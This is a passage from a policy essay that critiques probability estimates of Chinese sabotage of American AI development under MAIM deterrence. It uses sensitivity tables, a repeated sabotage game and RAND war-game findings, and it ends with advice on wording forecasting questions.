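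Delaney's figure, however, is about what China would believe once American superintelligence was a real prospect. Mazarr accepts that opinions could change if one clear threshold appeared. His evidence is a good reason to expect little danger soon, but a weaker reason to expect the same in ten years.

### How much the answer moves

It would be hard to justify choosing between 60% and 70% for any of Delaney's figures. The table shows the result if they are all ten percentage points too high or too low.

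| Figures used | Chance of effective attacks | Chance that the United States also backs down |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 70%, 60%, 60% (Delaney's) | 42% | 25% |
| 80%, 70%, 70% | 56% | 39% |

Changing one figure by ten points moves the final result by about four. Larger errors are likely because a forecaster may be wrong in the same direction on more than one figure. Someone who overestimates how seriously governments take superintelligence, for instance, will probably also overestimate both China's fear and its willingness to act on it.

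Delaney's estimate also has no date, and it assumes that the United States is trying to build superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance of a serious American attempt by the end of 2035, the chance of effective Chinese attacks by then is 30% × 42%, or about 13%. With a 10% chance of an attempt it is about 4%, and with a 60% chance about 25%. People who accept Delaney's estimate could therefore differ sixfold on the chance of attacks by that date, depending on how likely they think an American attempt is.

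Spread evenly over the nine years from the end of 2026, the 13% is about 1.5% a year. But this average is probably misleading, because the danger would be concentrated in the months or years when China believed the Americans were close.

### What the 25% leaves out

Delaney's 25% is the chance that China causes a long delay in AI development and the United States then backs down. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months, but by his own definitions that chance is at least 42%, because the delay happens before the United States decides whether to back down. The higher figure is more relevant to the likelihood of an attack.

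A threat might also work without an attack. If American leaders slowed their project because they expected sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded completely, but Delaney's calculation would count this as a failure because no Chinese attack caused the delay. He recognizes that the United States might not race, or at least not openly, if it expected to be attacked and then give in. His three numbers don't include that possibility, so 25% may understate the chance that MAIM restrains the United States.

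Delaney's 60% estimate combines the chance that China attacks with the chance that its attacks delay American AI by six months. Even if China were certain to attack, its attacks would have to cause that delay at least 60% of the time to justify his figure. If the chance of an attack were only 80%, they would have to cause it 75% of the time. The owner of a data center has a different concern, because an attack that delays American AI by only three months may still destroy the building.

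That success rate is hard to reach because the mildest attacks are the most likely but do the least damage. Even destroying buildings may not be enough. In the quantitative model of attacks on computing hardware described earlier, a single wave of strikes on up to 90% of a country's computing power delayed AI only slightly, because companies were adding new chips so fast. Strikes that also destroyed chip factories, or that continued as new data centers opened, caused longer delays. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

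Separating the methods gives a clearer estimate. The following numbers are invented, and assume that China already fears disempowerment.

| Most violent method China uses | Chance that China goes this far | Chance of a six-month delay if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 35% | none | 0% |
| hacking or covert sabotage | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| missile strikes or worse | 15% | 80% | 12% |

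The chance of any attack is 65%, but the chance of an effective one is only 24.5%. Multiplying both by Delaney's 70% estimate for China's fear gives 46% and 17%. On these assumptions, 42% would be roughly right for the chance of any attack but far too high for the chance of a six-month delay.

### How China's choice depends on the American response

Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, but he treats the three claims as largely independent when he multiplies their probabilities. The multiplication is still correct as long as 60% is the chance that the United States backs down given that China has attacked.

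Those cases may be unusual. Suppose the American president is equally likely to be cautious or combative, and that China can tell which. China carries out effective attacks on a cautious president 80% of the time, and the president backs down after 90% of those attacks. It attacks a combative one 40% of the time, and the president backs down after 30% of those attacks. On average, China attacks 60% of the time. But two-thirds of the attacks are on cautious presidents, so the United States backs down after 70% of them. Using 70% instead of 60% for the chance that the United States backs down raises Delaney's final result from 25% to 29%.

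Being attacked might also have the opposite effect and make a cautious president combative, as the attack on Pearl Harbor did to American opinion. A forecaster should therefore imagine that China has already disabled several data centers, perhaps killing people, before asking how the United States would respond. A forecaster who asks in the abstract whether Americans want to avoid a world war will probably overestimate the chance of restraint.

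### Comparing RAND's judgment with Delaney's

Only a small part of Delaney's 42% concerns events that would probably lead to war. In the invented table of attack methods, the chance of missile strikes or worse is 15% once China fears disempowerment. Multiplying by his 70% gives 10.5%. If the chance of a serious American attempt by the end of 2035 is 30%, the overall chance is about 3%. Some would call a 3% chance of war low, as Burdette and Demelash do, while others would call it alarming.

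The two analyses still differ in substance. Delaney's estimate covers only attempts to stop the leader from getting superintelligence, the kind of attack that the RAND paper considers less likely. It leaves out an American attack on a Chinese project to protect a lead, which an estimate of the total danger between the two countries would need to include. The nuclear precedents cannot settle the disagreement because nuclear-armed great powers have had few clear opportunities to attack one another's programs.

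### Sabotage without war

Sabotage can be frequent even when war is unlikely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China, much as earlier theorists modeled the competition in nuclear weapons.

A simple game shows how two governments could sabotage each other even though both would prefer not to. The payoffs are invented, and the American payoff is listed first.

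| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **United States sabotages** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The United States gains ten points by sabotaging the Chinese project, whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 40 points each, although they would get 50 each if both refrained.

Restraint becomes possible if the two play the game again and again and can detect each other's sabotage. Suppose each country refrains until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages in every later round. By cheating once, a country gains 10 points now and loses 10 in every round after that. If *d* is the value of a point in the next round compared with one today, cheating pays when

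10 > 10 × *d*/(1 − *d*)

A government cheats when *d*, the weight it gives to later rounds, is below one-half. If it thinks the race will be over next year, it gives later rounds almost no weight and cheats, but if it expects decades of gradual competition, it has more to lose by cheating.

Mazarr's belief that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps therefore makes his proposal more plausible. He wants the two countries to start with a formal promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then build confidence gradually. In this game, such a promise could last a long time if progress were slow and sabotage were easy to detect. It would be least reliable near the end of a fast race, and sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault would weaken it at every stage.

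### Breakwater and other war games

RAND has also begun to study preventive attacks by having people play out the AI race. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published in April 2026, introduces a game called Breakwater. RAND designed it to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The attacks it studies include those meant to secure a lead and those meant to stop the other side from reaching AGI first.

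RAND describes the results as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. Analysts can use them to decide what to look for, but not to estimate a rate of attack.

An earlier RAND exercise gives some evidence about which beliefs lead to aggressive advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president after intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

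Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about the danger of AI to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. An aggressive response might mean spending more money or giving laboratories access to classified data, which are both far short of an attack.

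These results fit the RAND framework, in which an expected shift in power increases the pressure to attack. But the participants held their own beliefs, and those who believed in a lasting advantage may also have been more hawkish in general. In that case, the belief would not have caused their advice. The designers could test this by telling a random half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would not.

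Other games have looked at how the United States would respond to an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games covers seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, and the players included former federal officials. In the games, China exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and job losses to AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The designers wrote these attacks into the scenario, so they are not evidence that China would carry them out.

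The players' difficulties are more informative. They struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart quickly enough to respond. Real investigators would have the same trouble if a transformer burned down near an unpopular data center, since the fire could have been set by a local extremist or someone China had hired, or it could have been an accident. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents also found that they first needed to know who or what was responsible.

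Slow attribution matters for Delaney's estimate because the United States cannot back down in response to a Chinese threat if it does not know that China caused the damage. It might repair the data center and continue its work.

Each side can also badly misread what the other is doing. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door U.S.-China crisis simulation that he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In an AI crisis, moving a laboratory's staff and models to a protected site could easily cause the same confusion. The owner might consider the move purely defensive, while a rival might think the laboratory was preparing for a final push to superintelligence.

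### What games can show about real leaders

War games can reveal options and misunderstandings that their designers had not considered, but they are much worse at showing how often real leaders would order an attack. Players know that starting a nuclear war in a game will not kill anyone, so some may take risks that a president would never take. Others may be unusually careful because colleagues are watching.

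The number of runs is also small. If players launched no attack in any of six runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate six runs without an attack would happen about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that each run is independent and that the players behave exactly like real leaders. The same researchers often write the scenario, choose the players and run every session, so six runs may provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

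Comparisons between groups in a game are more reliable than the game's overall rate of attack. If groups that believe sabotage is easy attack twice as often as groups that believe it is hard, some of that difference may carry over to real governments, even if both groups attack far more often than real governments would.

### Wording a forecasting question

Forecasting platforms and expert surveys can collect estimates from many people and later compare them with what happened. This works only if each question has a deadline and a clear way to settle it, which Delaney's three claims lack. A suitable question might be: "Before January 1, 2030, will the US government publicly conclude that China deliberately disabled an American data center used to train AI models for at least seven days?"

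The wording excludes hackers who only gain access to a network, as Volt Typhoon has done, and failed attacks that cause a brief interruption. It also excludes successful attacks that the government never discovers or keeps secret. If the chance of a successful attack were 10% and the government would publicly blame China half the time, the correct answer to the question would be 5%, and someone who wanted to know the danger to data centers would have to double it.

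The question would count an attack during a war over Taiwan, even if China aimed to hinder the American military. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun. A separate question about attacks before any fighting between the two countries would come closer to measuring the risk of a preventive attack.

A single outcome would reveal little about which forecasters were right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of an attack and another gives 5%. If no attack happens, the evidence favors the lower estimate by 95 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. If an attack happens, the evidence favors the higher estimate by 5 to 1.

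Questions about smaller events would provide evidence of forecasters' skill sooner. Forecasters could estimate each year the chance that either government will publicly accuse the other of sabotaging an AI project, or that the two will agree on a way to investigate a suspicious data center failure together. A good record on these questions would not prove that a forecaster could predict an attack, but it would be a better reason to trust their estimate than no record.
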